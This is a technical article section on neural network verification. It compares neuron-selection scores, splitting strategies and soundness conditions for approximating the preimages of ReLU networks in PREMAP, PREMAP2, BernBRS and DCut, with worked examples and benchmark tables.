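y = 1 − 10·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.8) − 0.01·ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

with the condition y ≥ 0.5. The preimage is almost the whole square, but the first under-approximation covers only about 12% of it. The table below gives the scores after division by the largest value, and the weighted total uses the weights that PREMAP2 adopted.

| | Neuron x₁ + x₂ − 1.8 | Neuron x₁ − x₂ |
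|---|---|---|
| Range | −3.8 to 0.2 | −2 to 2 |
| Share of inputs with h ≥ 0 | 0.5% | 50% |
| balance | 0.01 | 1 |
| gap | 0.19 | 1 |
| area | 1 | 0.003 |
| under | 1 | 0.005 |
| extra | 1 | 0.004 |
| Weighted total | 2.30 | 0.26 |
| Coverage after the cut | over 99% | about 12% |

Both the balance rule and "gap" on its own would choose the second neuron, because neither takes the output into account. The better cut puts only 0.5% of the square in one branch, but it makes the bound almost exact on the rest.

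### How the weights were chosen

PREMAP2 ranks neurons by a weighted sum of scores. To set the weights, Björklund and colleagues ran the algorithm on random images and patches with many random weightings, and measured how much the approximation improved per second, including the time spent computing the scores. They then fitted a kernel ridge regression, which predicts the result for an untried weighting from the results for similar ones. They adopted weights of 1.0 for "extra", 0.75 for "area", 0.5 for "under" and 0.25 for "gap", and left out the other six scores.

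They also fitted the two kinds of approximation separately. These are the best weightings for each number of scores, with the predicted rate of improvement:

| Scores used | Under-approximation | Rate | Over-approximation | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | extra 1, area 1 | 0.863 | extra 1, area 0.75 | 0.669 |
| 3 | area 1, extra 0.75, gap 0.5 | 0.890 | extra 1, area 0.75, under 0.5 | 0.688 |
| 4 | area 1, extra 0.75, gap 0.5, under 0.25 | 0.886 | extra 1, under 0.75, area 0.75, gap 0.25 | 0.699 |

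Many weightings are about equally good, because the predictions have uncertainties of roughly 0.01. "Extra" and "area" provide nearly all the benefit. For under-approximations, adding "gap" raises the predicted rate by 3%, and a fourth score adds nothing. Tuning the exact weights is therefore not worth much effort, though a user with a very different kind of network might want to repeat it, since Björklund and colleagues used only image classifiers.

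In an earlier round of tuning for running time, "balance" and "lower" were among the worst scores, and runs that gave them weight tended to take longer. Worst-case verifiers use "lower", so its poor result fits the argument that their rules don't carry over. But the most useful scores, like BaBSR, weigh a neuron's error by its effect on the output. PREMAP's balance rule had dropped that weighting along with the focus on the worst input. BaBSR itself is not among the ten scores, so it could still be competitive.

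### Patches on traffic signs

The main test of PREMAP2 is the experiment with patches on traffic signs, which has a ten-minute limit and target ratios of 0.9 and 1.1. The images come from GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, and have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour channels. The pixels in a patch can take any colour, so they cover all the stickers or graffiti that could appear in that position. Björklund and colleagues chose images evenly from all classes and placed the patches at random.

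The table compares PREMAP2 with the original PREMAP and with ProbSpec, which splits only inputs, on a fully connected and a convolutional network. It covers the hard cases, in which at least one method had to split.

| Method | Network | Completed, under | Average ratio, under | Completed, over | Average ratio, over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREMAP | Fully connected | 32% | 0.37 | 4% | 2.05 |
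| PREMAP | Convolutional | 30% | 0.31 | 0% | 8.65 |
| PREMAP2 | Fully connected | 79% | 0.84 | 61% | 1.30 |
| PREMAP2 | Convolutional | 68% | 0.69 | 50% | 1.94 |
| ProbSpec | Fully connected | 4% | 0.05 | 0% | 8.18 |
| ProbSpec | Convolutional | 5% | 0.05 | 0% | 17.61 |

PREMAP2 completed more than twice as many hard under-approximations as PREMAP. It also took about half the time or less, averaging 146 seconds instead of 420 for the fully connected network and 221 instead of 425 for the convolutional one. The difference is larger for hard over-approximations, of which PREMAP completed almost none. Across all over-approximations, including the easy ones, the three methods are much closer, completing between 85% and 94%.

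ProbSpec's results show that input splits are badly suited to this task. Even a 3 × 3 patch has 27 free inputs, because each pixel has three colour values, and a 6 × 6 patch has 108. Halving each of the 27 inputs once produces about 134 million boxes.

The result for under-approximations also held in an earlier round with 500 patches per network. Among the patches that needed splitting, the new version completed 60% on the fully connected network and 54% on the convolutional one, compared with 21% and 16% for PREMAP.

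Patches centred within ten pixels of the image's centre, where the sign is, generally take longer than those near the edge. Björklund and colleagues also moved a 4 × 4 patch across a speed-limit sign and recorded how many iterations each position needed. Positions around the digit 5 needed more iterations. They attribute this to the network being strongly non-linear there, because other speed-limit signs differ only in that digit.

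### Which improvements mattered most

PREMAP2 differs from PREMAP in more than its neuron scores, so the patch results alone don't show that the scores made the difference. An ablation study, which switches off one improvement at a time, gives better evidence. Björklund and colleagues ran it with random patches on GTSRB and two other image datasets, SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (everyday objects and animals), using both types of network. They left out every task that needed only the first round of bound optimisation, since the improvements can't affect those.

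For under-approximations, the new scores helped most, ahead of the shortcuts and the recomputed neuron ranges. For over-approximations, the scores and the shortcuts helped most. The scores reuse stored bounds and samples, so choosing a better neuron takes almost no extra time. The study plots the average ratio over time, which lets us rank the improvements but not determine how much of the rise from 32% to 79% is due to the scores.

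### Why convolutional networks stay hard

A convolutional layer applies each of its small filters at every position in the image, so it has few weights but many neurons. The first layer of the network in the patch experiment has 30 × 30 positions and 32 filters, which gives 28,800 ReLU neurons. The fully connected network has only 900 neurons across its three hidden layers.

Most of the 28,800 neurons stay stable because a small patch can't affect them. The filters are 3 × 3 pixels, so a 6 × 6 patch reaches at most 8 × 8 positions in the first layer, or 2,048 neurons. Later layers combine neighbouring positions, which spreads the patch's influence. It can reach up to 2,048 neurons in the second convolutional layer and all 256 in the last. In total, the patch can affect up to 4,352 neurons, nearly five times as many as there are in the whole fully connected network.

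With so many neurons, each cut usually removes only a small part of the total error. Computing each round of bounds also takes longer, so fewer cuts fit into ten minutes. A better score helps find the few neurons that contribute most to the error, but if the error is spread over thousands of them, no single cut can remove much of it.

### Newer rules for probability and volume

Two recent methods account for drawbacks of a split that PREMAP2's scores leave out. *BaB-prob*, which uses neuron splits to bound the probability of an output condition, considers how precisely it can describe the boundary between the two branches. At a deeper neuron, this boundary can bend, and the method has only linear lower and upper bounds on the pre-activation. Where the lower bound is negative and the upper bound is not, the bounds don't determine which branch an input belongs to. The neuron's uncertainty level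 is the probability of such inputs.

For a first-layer neuron, this level is zero. For the second-layer neuron z = ReLU(x) − 0.5, with x between −1 and 1, the linear bounds are x − 0.5 and x/2 if the lower slope is 1. These bounds leave the sign of z undecided for x between 0 and 0.5, which is a quarter of the inputs. A low level is better because a high one means that the probability bounds will stay loose after the cut. The paper bases two selection rules on this level and reports better results than earlier probabilistic verifiers on problems with medium to large numbers of inputs. None of PREMAP2's ten scores measures this loss, although it affects preimages too.

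The other method, *BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026), changes where to cut and how many neurons to cut at once. It computes inner and outer approximations together, for networks whose activation functions are polynomials instead of ReLUs. It bounds each activation between two parallel lines. A neuron's contribution to the total error is the vertical distance between its lines, multiplied by the output's sensitivity to the neuron. These contributions add up exactly to the distance between the upper and lower output bounds. Each neuron's score is three quarters of its contribution, because halving its range divides the distance between its lines by about four. Unlike PREMAP2's weighted sum, this score has no weights to tune.

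Halving the range can still be a poor cut, because a pre-activation is rarely near the ends of its range. If a first-layer neuron gives equal weight to 784 independent inputs, each spread evenly over an interval, its range is about 97 standard deviations wide. Nearly all inputs give a pre-activation within four standard deviations of the mean, a band that covers about 8% of the range. Albool and Shoukry therefore estimate the mean and standard deviation from samples and restrict the neuron to this central band.

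The method cuts at several neurons at once, chosen from those with the largest contributions. One branch keeps every chosen neuron in its central part and holds almost all the volume. Each neuron adds two more branches, one for inputs that put it below its central part and one for inputs that put it above. Ten neurons produce at most 21 branches, whereas cutting every branch into three for each neuron would produce 59,049.

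In 108 runs on image classifiers with up to 2.3 million parameters, a baseline that split only inputs never certified any of the preimage, despite a median of 4,095 splits. BernBRS made about 400 splits per run and covered between 2% and 85% of the preimage, depending on the network and the size of the input region. The comparison doesn't show how much the joint cuts contributed, because the baseline made no neuron cuts. It also doesn't include PREMAP2, which can't handle these activation functions.

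Restricting a ReLU neuron to its central part makes it exactly linear only if that part excludes zero. PREMAP2's shortcut already does something similar when it fixes every neuron whose samples all have the same sign. BernBRS also keeps the rare inputs outside the central part as separate branches, because a sound over-approximation must include them.

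## Turning neuron cuts into regions of the input space

After choosing a cut, PREMAP has to describe which inputs belong to each side. An input split only adds one inequality to each half, such as x₂ ≤ 0.5 or x₂ ≥ 0.5. A ReLU split divides the inputs by the sign of a neuron's pre-activation h(x), which is a complicated function of x when the neuron is deep in the network. To return polytopes, the method has to replace h(x) ≥ 0 with linear inequalities, and a careless replacement can make the result wrong.

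### Where the boundary runs

Splitting on a first-layer neuron divides an input polytope exactly in two, because the neuron's pre-activation h(x) is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The inputs with h(x) = 0 form a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions. In Zhang and colleagues' parking task, the chosen neuron changes sign along the line x₂ = −0.99x₁ + 0.97, which runs almost diagonally across lot 1. One polytope gets the extra inequality 0.99x₁ + x₂ − 0.97 ≥ 0, and the other gets the reverse.

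Now suppose that the toy network's two neurons feed a second-layer neuron with pre-activation

h = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 0.5.

Its boundary runs horizontally from (−1, 0.5) to (0, 0.5), then diagonally to (0.5, 0), then vertically down to (0.5, −1). The active side, where h ≥ 0, is L-shaped and not convex, so no single polytope can describe it.

The boundary bends where an earlier neuron changes sign. If the algorithm has already cut along x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0, then h is linear in each quadrant and its boundary there is straight. In general, a ReLU split cuts a subregion along a plane once every earlier neuron that feeds into the chosen one has a fixed sign there, either because it was already stable or because an earlier cut fixed it.

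### The strip between two linear bounds

If some earlier neurons are still unstable, linear relaxation can at least enclose h between two linear functions of the input:

m(x) ≤ h(x) ≤ M(x) for every x in the subregion.

The method must use the right one of these functions to describe each branch. In the active branch, the output bounds replace ReLU(h) with h, which is correct only where h ≥ 0. An under-approximation may therefore include an input in the active piece only if h is certainly non-negative there, which m(x) ≥ 0 ensures. In the inactive branch, the bounds replace ReLU(h) with 0, which is correct only where h ≤ 0, so for the same reason the inactive piece needs M(x) ≤ 0.

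In an over-approximation, the active piece must contain every preimage point with h ≥ 0, so it can exclude only inputs where h is certainly negative. It therefore uses the weaker inequality M(x) ≥ 0, and the inactive piece uses m(x) ≤ 0.

| Approximation | Active piece | Inactive piece | Inputs with m(x) < 0 < M(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under | m(x) ≥ 0 | M(x) ≤ 0 | in neither piece |
| Over | M(x) ≥ 0 | m(x) ≤ 0 | may be in both pieces |

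The inputs in the last column form a strip around the true boundary. Under-approximations omit this strip, while the two pieces of an over-approximation can overlap there, so the sum of their volumes can exceed the volume of their union.

The strip can be wide. For the second-layer neuron above, with lower slopes of 1, the bounds are m = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 and M = (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2. The inequality m ≥ 0 holds on a triangle of area 1.125, and M ≤ 0 holds on one of area 0.5. The strip covers the remaining 2.375, or 59% of the square. Cutting along x₁ = 0 reduces the strip's total area to 1.25, and then cutting along x₂ = 0 removes it. The gap between m and M comes entirely from the relaxation error of earlier neurons, so it disappears when those neurons are fixed.

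A method can keep the strip as a third piece, using the output bounds computed before the cut. Those bounds hold throughout the parent subregion, which includes the strip. This gives disjoint polytopes for both kinds of approximation.

### Does any plane between the bounds work?

PREMAP describes this step more simply. Zhang and colleagues note that a neuron's sign constraint can't go directly into a polytope, so they replace it with a linear one. They use m(x) ≥ 0 for one piece and −m(x) ≥ 0 for the other, where m(x) is the lower bound. They add that any linear function between the lower and upper bounds is a valid splitting plane "to form disjoint polytopes".

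The claim that the pieces are disjoint is correct, because the two sides of a plane overlap only along the plane itself. But some inputs can still end up in the wrong piece.

A network with one input is enough to show this. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let

a = ReLU(x), h = a − 0.25, with the condition 0.1 − ReLU(h) ≥ 0.

The condition holds when a is at most 0.35, so the true preimage is x ≤ 0.35, which has length 1.35. We cut at the second neuron, h, while the first is still unstable. The usual starting rule gives the first neuron a lower slope of 0, so a ≥ 0 and m(x) = −0.25. The upper line gives a ≤ (x + 1)/2, so M(x) = x/2 + 0.25.

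If both pieces use the lower bound, the active piece requires −0.25 ≥ 0 and is empty, while the inactive piece requires 0.25 ≥ 0 and covers the whole interval. The inactive piece treats ReLU(h) as 0, so the output expression equals 0.1 and the output condition appears to hold everywhere. The supposed under-approximation is therefore the whole interval, including x = 1, where h is 0.75 and the output expression is actually −0.65, which violates the condition.

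The sound version requires M(x) ≤ 0 in the inactive piece, which leaves x ≤ −0.5. The active piece is still empty. Coverage is 0.5/1.35, or 37%.

Cutting at the first neuron before cutting at h works much better. For x ≤ 0, a is 0 and the condition holds. For x ≥ 0, a equals x, so h = x − 0.25 is linear and its boundary is exactly x = 0.25. The two cuts give the pieces [−1, 0], [0, 0.25] and [0.25, 0.35], which together are the whole preimage.

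| Cuts | How the pieces are described | Inputs claimed | Coverage ratio | Sound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Interval and output bound | x ≤ −0.73 | 0.20 | Yes |
| h only | Lower bound as the plane for both pieces | All | 1.48 | No |
| h only | m ≥ 0 and M ≤ 0 | x ≤ −0.5 | 0.37 | Yes |
| First neuron only | Exact plane x = 0 | x ≤ 0.13 | 0.84 | Yes |
| First neuron, then h | Exact planes x = 0 and x = 0.25 | x ≤ 0.35 | 1 | Yes |

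The error in the second row depends on the slope. With a lower slope of α, the plane lies at x = 0.25/α (or outside the interval if α is below 0.25), and the inactive piece is taken to include everything to its left. This is correct for slopes of at least 5/7 and wrong for smaller ones. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound on the neuron, so a valid m can still give an unsafe plane.

Using the upper bound for both pieces is no safer. If we change the condition to a − 0.1 − ReLU(h) ≥ 0, the true preimage is x ≥ 0.1. In the active branch, the expression becomes a − 0.1 − (a − 0.25) = 0.15, so the condition appears to hold everywhere in that branch. But the upper bound puts the plane at x = −0.5, so the active piece includes x = 0, where the expression is actually −0.1.

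Over-approximations can fail as well. The opposite condition, ReLU(h) − 0.1 ≥ 0, has the preimage x ≥ 0.35. With the plane m(x) = −0.25, the active piece is again empty and the inactive piece is the whole interval. On the inactive piece, the output expression is treated as −0.1, so every input is excluded. The supposed over-approximation is therefore empty, although the preimage has length 0.65.

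A sound over-approximation can look worse than it is if we add up the volumes of its overlapping pieces. For the original condition and a lower slope of 1, the inactive piece is [−1, 0.25] and the active piece is [−0.5, 0.35]. Their union is exactly the preimage, so the coverage ratio is 1, but their lengths add up to 2.10, which would give a ratio of 1.56.

### When a single plane is harmless

The single plane is always safe for first-layer neurons, because m and M are then the same function. It can also be safe for deeper neurons. If a neuron has a positive coefficient in a lower output bound, the method needs a lower line for ReLU(h). Both h and 0 are at most ReLU(h) for every h, so the bound holds even for inputs on the wrong side of the cut. With a negative coefficient, as in the example, the method needs an upper line, and neither h nor 0 is valid on the wrong side. For over-approximations,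 the roles of the two signs are reversed.

This exception no longer applies when the method uses split multipliers. The added term βh is positive outside the inactive branch, so the bound can be wrong there whatever the sign of the coefficient. Neuron ranges tightened using the cut are also valid only on the branch's side of it. Describing the branches accurately therefore matters more with these improvements, which make ReLU splits more effective.

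Another way to make a single plane safe is to treat it as a slanted input cut. The method then recomputes the output bounds on each side and assumes a sign for h only if the bounds prove it. With the plane m(x) = 0, the neuron is certainly active on one side but may stay unstable on the other. The two pieces are disjoint and sound, but the neuron's relaxation error may remain in one of them.

### What PREMAP and PREMAP2 specify

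In the main algorithm of the PREMAP papers, Zhang and colleagues define the two subregions by the true sign of h(x). Each approximation consists of the inputs in a subregion that satisfy the output bounds, and these sets are sound and disjoint. The problem arises only later, when the paper replaces the true sign with a plane to write each set as a polytope. The paper's illustration doesn't show the problem because it uses a neuron whose linear function is exact.

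The wording has also changed between versions. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues wrote in a footnote that linear lower and upper bounds on the neuron can approximate the subregion boundary. This is compatible with the sound choice of m ≥ 0 for one piece and M ≤ 0 for the other. By 2024, when they extended the method to over-approximations, the text explicitly used the lower bound for both pieces, and the published 2025 version kept this.

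This doesn't affect the controller results in the earlier sections, which used input splits. The reported coverage for ReLU splits probably isn't inflated either. If the original PREMAP divides its samples by the neuron's true sign, as Björklund and colleagues do in PREMAP2, the coverage ratios describe the sound sets with bent boundaries. But they don't measure how much volume would remain after converting those sets to sound polytopes.

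In the one-input example, if the inactive piece keeps the true sign condition h < 0, it contains every x below 0.25, and coverage is 93%. With the sound linear inequalities for the same cut, coverage is only 37%.

PREMAP2's pseudocode splits inputs by the true sign of h, with h < 0 in one branch and h ≥ 0 in the other, and stores the inputs in each branch that satisfy the linear output bounds. This is sound, but the stored pieces need not be polytopes. Elsewhere, PREMAP2 uses the linear inequalities M(x) ≥ 0 and m(x) < 0 as outer bounds on the two branches, to tighten the ranges of earlier neurons and to draw new samples. Since an outer bound also admits inputs from the wrong side, PREMAP2 runs each candidate sample through the network and discards those with the wrong sign. In the example, the outer bound on the active branch is x ≥ −0.5 but the branch starts at x = 0.25, so PREMAP2 discards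 half the candidates.

Bent pieces are good enough for some purposes, such as runtime monitoring, which only requires checking whether an input belongs to a piece. A program does this by evaluating the chosen neurons and the output inequalities, which takes little more than one pass through the network. But tools that calculate exact volumes or optimise over a region usually require a list of linear inequalities. The verification procedure in the 2023 PREMAP paper, for example, requires exact polytope volumes.

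According to the README reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *Premap2* page, a call to the library returns the location of the saved results. The README doesn't specify which inequalities the program saves after a ReLU split, so users who need polytopes should check the saved regions before relying on them. A quick test for an under-approximation is to sample points from each polytope and run them through the network. One point that fails the output condition proves that the region is wrong, but passing the test doesn't prove that it is right. A conclusive check is to verify, for each cut, that m(x) ≥ 0 or M(x) ≤ 0 holds on the whole polytope. This takes one small linear program per cut, because the function and the region's constraints are linear.

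### Why ReLU splitting eventually gives the exact preimage

ReLU splitting has a theoretical advantage over input splitting because it can finish. Zhang and colleagues prove this for the question of whether at least a fraction p of the allowed inputs meet the output condition. Their procedure refines an under-approximation and returns "true" once the approximation covers that fraction. It returns "false" if it has fixed every unstable neuron and the approximation still covers too little. Such a procedure is complete if it always reaches an answer and its "false" answers are correct.

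The proof has three steps:

1. A network has finitely many neurons, so a finite number of ReLU splits fixes the sign of every unstable neuron in every subregion.
2. With all signs fixed, the network is linear in each subregion and linear relaxation has nothing left to approximate. The lower bound Lᵢ(x) then equals gᵢ(x) for every output inequality.
3. The inputs with Lᵢ(x) ≥ 0 are therefore exactly those with gᵢ(x) ≥ 0. The union over all subregions is the exact preimage, and if its volume is too small, the property is false.

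The second step requires fixing every neuron. If even one remains unstable, there can be a gap between Lᵢ and gᵢ, and a shortfall in volume might then come from the relaxation instead of the network.

Fixing all the neurons also solves the boundary problem, though this isn't in the proof. First-layer neurons have flat boundaries. Once their signs are fixed, second-layer pre-activations are linear in the inputs, so second-layer boundaries are flat too, and the same holds for each later layer. Every final subregion is therefore a polytope, and no strips remain. The mistake in the plane rule doesn't affect the completeness result, as long as the method computes each plane after fixing the neurons in earlier layers.

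That proviso matters if the method cuts at a deep neuron first. Suppose we cut at h in the one-input example and store the sound inequality x ≤ −0.5 for the inactive branch. If we later cut at the first neuron but keep the stored inequality, the interval from −0.5 to 0.25 stays uncovered. If we store only "h is negative" and recompute the linear function after the second cut, we get h = x − 0.25 for x ≥ 0 and recover the same three pieces as before. A program should therefore store the signs and derive the planes from them when it writes out the final polytopes.

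In practice, runs stop long before they fix every neuron, since fixing them all could require a separate piece for each activation pattern. The published procedure also returns "unknown" if it reaches its iteration limit, so the completeness result holds only if the limit is high enough for the procedure to finish first.

For input splits, Zhang and colleagues prove only that a "true" answer is correct. Repeatedly halving a box may never make every neuron stable, as with the slanted preimage boundary in the section on input coordinates.

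### DCut: a separate region for the strip

A verifier called DCut cuts the input space along slanted planes taken from neurons, and it treats the strip as a region of its own. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, motivate it with a network that computes the larger of two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1:

output = ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x).

The task is to prove that the output never exceeds 1. Linear relaxation gives an upper bound of (x + y + 1)/2, which can reach 1.5. Input splits improve this bound but can't complete the proof. However many times we halve the range of x towards 1, the second neuron is still unstable in the last box, and the bound there is still slightly above 1. A single cut along y = x completes the proof, because the output is y on one side and x on the other, and neither exceeds 1.

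DCut first computes linear bounds m and M for each neuron. If the output bounds don't prove the property, it tests one input, such as the centre of the box, in case it violates the property. It then chooses an unstable neuron and creates up to three subproblems:

- m(x) ≥ 0, where the neuron is certainly active;
- M(x) ≤ 0, where it is certainly inactive;
- m(x) ≤ 0 ≤ M(x), the strip, where its sign may still be unknown.

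These regions cover the original region and overlap only along their boundaries. For a first-layer neuron the strip has no width, so two regions are enough.

Standard bound propagation requires a box-shaped input region, but these regions have slanted sides. DCut therefore changes the coordinate system so that one new coordinate is proportional to the neuron's linear bound. The cut becomes a limit on that coordinate, and the change of coordinates acts as an extra linear layer in front of the network. DCut finds the ranges of the new coordinates with linear programs, which also show whether a region is empty. These programs contain only the inputs and the cuts made so far, so they are much smaller than programs that include every neuron.

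The new box can be larger than the region it encloses. In the two-input example, the bounds in the rotated coordinates still allow an output of 1.5. DCut completes the proof by returning to the original coordinates and recomputing the bounds with the second neuron fixed. It keeps the neuron bounds from earlier steps for this purpose, since they remain valid in every smaller region.

Hjort and Rezine compared DCut with ReluVal, an established verifier from 2018 that splits only inputs, on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. The table gives the share of instances in which DCut did better, where an instance is one network paired with one safety property. Depth is the number of cuts made to reach a subproblem.

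| Measure | Property 1 (44 instances) | Property 3 (39 instances) | All properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer subproblems | 86.4% | 100% | 93.5% |
| Lower average depth | 22.7% | 87.2% | 45.8% |
| Shorter run time | Not given | Not given | 11.6% |

DCut sometimes verified far fewer subproblems than ReluVal. On one instance of property 3, DCut verified 64 and ReluVal 33,000. On one instance of property 1, DCut verified 17,532 and ReluVal 621,592. But DCut was faster in only 11.6% of instances, which Hjort and Rezine attribute to the linear programs. About nine in ten runs took less than ten seconds, and these averaged 0.69 seconds.

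The experiment shows that slanted cuts can be much better than axis-parallel ones and still be slower overall. The networks have only five inputs, so input splits work at their best and ReluVal can process many boxes quickly. On images, slanted cuts should have a larger advantage over input splits, but the linear programs would also grow. For each new region, finding the range of every new coordinate presumably takes two linear programs per input, which is 10 for ACAS Xu and 1,568 for a 784-pixel image.

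DCut verifies properties and does not output preimages. It returns either "safe" or the first input it finds that violates the property. Hjort and Rezine prove that a "safe" answer is correct if the bounds and cuts are sound, but they don't guarantee that DCut terminates, because that depends on the quality of the bounds and on which neurons it chooses.

Its three-way cut would nevertheless suit preimage approximation, as the one-input example shows. The first cut at h gives an inactive region, x ≤ −0.5, and a strip from −0.5 to 1. We recompute the first neuron's lines on the strip, where the usual rule now gives a lower slope of 1, and cut at h again:

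- For x ≤ −0.125, h is certainly negative, and the condition holds.
- For x ≥ 0.25, the first neuron is stable and h = x − 0.25 is exact, so the condition holds up to x = 0.35.
- In the new strip, from −0.125 to 0.25, the upper bound on h never exceeds 0. The neuron is inactive there too, and the condition holds.

Two cuts at the same deep neuron thus recover the whole preimage with four sound, disjoint pieces. Cutting at the first neuron before h also takes two cuts but needs only three pieces. The three-way cut is therefore most useful when a deep neuron has so many unstable neurons before it that fixing them all first would take too many cuts.

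## Choosing between input and ReLU splits, and combining them

PREMAP's users must choose before a run whether to split inputs or ReLU neurons. The choice can matter a great deal. For example, one small network is easy to handle with ReLU splits but awkward with input splits, and another is the reverse.

### A network that suits ReLU splits

The first network is the one that Hjort and Rezine use to motivate DCut, with x and y between 0 and 1:

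max(x, y) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x).

Adding the condition max(x, y) ≤ 0.75 makes it a preimage problem. The preimage is a square with side 0.75 and area 0.5625.

Only the second neuron is unstable, with a range of [−1, 1], and linear relaxation gives the upper bound (x + y + 1)/2. This bound guarantees that the condition holds where x + y ≤ 0.5, a triangle that covers 22.2% of the preimage.

Splitting x at 0.5 narrows the neuron's range in the left half to [−0.5, 1]. The guaranteed part there is x + 2y ≤ 1.25, with an area of 0.25. In the right half it is 2x + y ≤ 1.25, which adds an area of only 0.016. Coverage rises to 47.2%, and splitting y instead gives the same result.

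| Cuts | Coverage |
|---|---|
| None | 22.2% |
| 1 input cut | 47.2% |
| 2 input cuts | 66.7% |
| 3 input cuts | 88.9% |
| 5 input cuts | 94.4% |
| 15 input cuts, forming a uniform 4 × 4 grid | 94.4% |
| 1 ReLU cut | 100% |

The rows for two, three and five input cuts show the results of always refining the subregion with the largest gap, as PREMAP does, and choosing the cut that adds the most area. This takes ten fewer cuts than the grid. But no number of input cuts reaches 100%. The line y = x runs through the corner of the preimage at (0.75, 0.75), so the neuron stays unstable in the box just below that corner, and the bound misses a small triangle there.

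A single ReLU split along y = x removes the problem. The output is y on one side and x on the other, so the two polytopes fit the preimage exactly.

### A network that suits input splits

The second network has one input x in [−1, 1] and k neurons: ReLU(x), ReLU(2x), and so on up to ReLU(kx). Their pre-activations all change sign at x = 0, so one input split at the midpoint makes every neuron linear on each half.

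A ReLU split makes only the chosen neuron linear, unless the method also updates the ranges of the others. Without such updates, a procedure that keeps splitting every branch can create 2ᵏ branches for k neurons, or 1,024 for ten, although only two contain any inputs. PREMAP avoids most of these splits because an empty branch contains no samples, so its estimated gap is zero and the priority rule never selects it. Making every neuron linear then takes at most 2k − 1 splits, or 19 for ten neurons, although one would be enough.

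For k = 3, take the condition 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x) − ReLU(3x) ≥ 0. The preimage runs from −1 to 1/6. If we cut at the steepest neuron first and leave the other ranges alone, coverage develops as follows:

| Cuts | Coverage |
|---|---|
| None | 29% |
| 1 ReLU cut | 57% |
| 2 ReLU cuts | 86% |
| 3 ReLU cuts | 94% |
| 4 ReLU cuts | 100% |
| 1 input cut | 100% |

Split multipliers don't help here. After the first cut, they add a multiple of x to the bound, but this term is zero at x = 0, where the upper lines of the remaining neurons have their largest error.

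Splitting an input is therefore useful when many neurons change sign near the same value of that input. Splitting ReLU neurons is useful when a few of them cause most of the error and their boundaries are slanted relative to the input axes. Real networks contain both kinds of neuron, so choosing between the two splits requires experiments.

### PREMAP's own comparison

Zhang and colleagues compared input splits with ReLU splits on under-approximations for three controllers. They aimed for 75% coverage and used narrow input boxes. The pole's angular speed, for example, spans only 0.1.

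| Controller | Polytopes, input | Polytopes, ReLU | Coverage, input | Coverage, ReLU | Seconds, input | Seconds, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 3 | 106 | 78.0% | 75.3% | 4.2 | 12.6 |
| Lunar lander | 36 | 134 | 75.1% | 75.1% | 35.1 | 14.2 |
| Dubinsrejoin | 2 | 226 | 94.5% | 75.0% | 3.6 | 34.9 |

Input splits needed far fewer polytopes on all three. Zhang and colleagues give an explanation similar to the k-neuron example, which is that one input split can stabilise several neurons at once, while a ReLU split stabilises one. On Dubinsrejoin, a single input split raised coverage to 94.5%, above the target.

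On the lunar lander, however, input splits took two and a half times as long as ReLU splits, even though they produced about a quarter as many polytopes. Each input split takes more computation because the greedy rule tries all eight inputs, bounding 16 halves, while a ReLU split bounds only two. This fits well with the measured times of about 1.0 second per input split and 0.11 seconds per ReLU split.

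With d inputs, a greedy input split bounds d times as many regions as a ReLU split, which suggests that it saves time only if it reduces the number of splits by more than a factor of roughly d. The reduction was about fourfold on the lunar lander, where d is 8, and about fiftyfold on the cart-pole, where d is 4. Parallel hardware lowers this threshold because it can bound several candidates at once.

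### PREMAP2 changes the result

That comparison used PREMAP's ReLU splits, and PREMAP2 has much better ones. Björklund and colleagues ran both programs with ReLU splits on the same controllers, with wider boxes and a ten-minute limit. They repeated each run with ten random seeds.

| Controller | Approximation | Pieces, PREMAP | Ratio, PREMAP | Seconds, PREMAP | Pieces, PREMAP2 | Ratio, PREMAP2 | Seconds, PREMAP2 |
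|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Under | 4,662 | 0.266 | 600 | 16 | 0.776 | 20.6 |
| Lunar lander | Under | 4,930 | 0.488 | 600 | 172 | 0.750 | 30.0 |
| Dubinsrejoin | Under | 3,725 | 0.000 | 600 | 1,421 | 0.465 | 596 |
| Cart-pole | Over | 98 | 1.237 | 11.5 | 10 | 1.235 | 3.1 |
| Lunar lander | Over | 53 | 1.232 | 8.4 | 11 | 1.195 | 1.6 |
| Dubinsrejoin | Over | 1,866 | 1.250 | 221 | 10 | 1.238 | 2.1 |

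Only some of the results on control tasks reach the speed-up of at least ten times given in the paper's introduction. For over-approximations, the speed-up is about 100 times on Dubinsrejoin, less than 4 times on the cart-pole, and only 1.3 times on VCAS, where the first polytope is already good enough.

The original PREMAP reached 75% coverage on Dubinsrejoin with ReLU splits in 35 seconds in the narrow box, but it covered nothing in ten minutes in the wider one. The varying coordinate is only twice as wide in the second box, though other coordinates may differ too. Success on a small box therefore seems to be a poor guide to performance on larger ones.

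Björklund and colleagues didn't run input splits on these tasks, but they remark that input splits might suit the cart-pole and Dubinsrejoin better. Zhang and colleagues had already published input-split results for the same three ranges, so we can compare the two sets of results.

| Controller | Approximation | Pieces, PREMAP input splits | Ratio, PREMAP | Seconds, PREMAP | Pieces, PREMAP2 ReLU splits | Ratio, PREMAP2 | Seconds, PREMAP2 |
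|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Under | 66 | 0.755 | 30.6 | 16 | 0.776 | 20.6 |
| Lunar lander | Under | 67 | 0.751 | 48.5 | 172 | 0.750 | 30.0 |
| Dubinsrejoin | Under | 211 | 0.751 | 182.8 | 1,421 | 0.465 | 596 |
| Cart-pole | Over | 22 | 1.246 | 11.5 | 10 | 1.235 | 3.1 |
| Lunar lander | Over | 23 | 1.246 | 19.2 | 11 | 1.195 | 1.6 |
| Dubinsrejoin | Over | 20 | 1.242 | 18.7 | 10 | 1.238 | 2.1 |

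PREMAP2's ReLU splits were faster than input splits in five of the six rows. In the sixth, input splits finished in three minutes, but ReLU splits failed, having covered less than half of the preimage after ten minutes.

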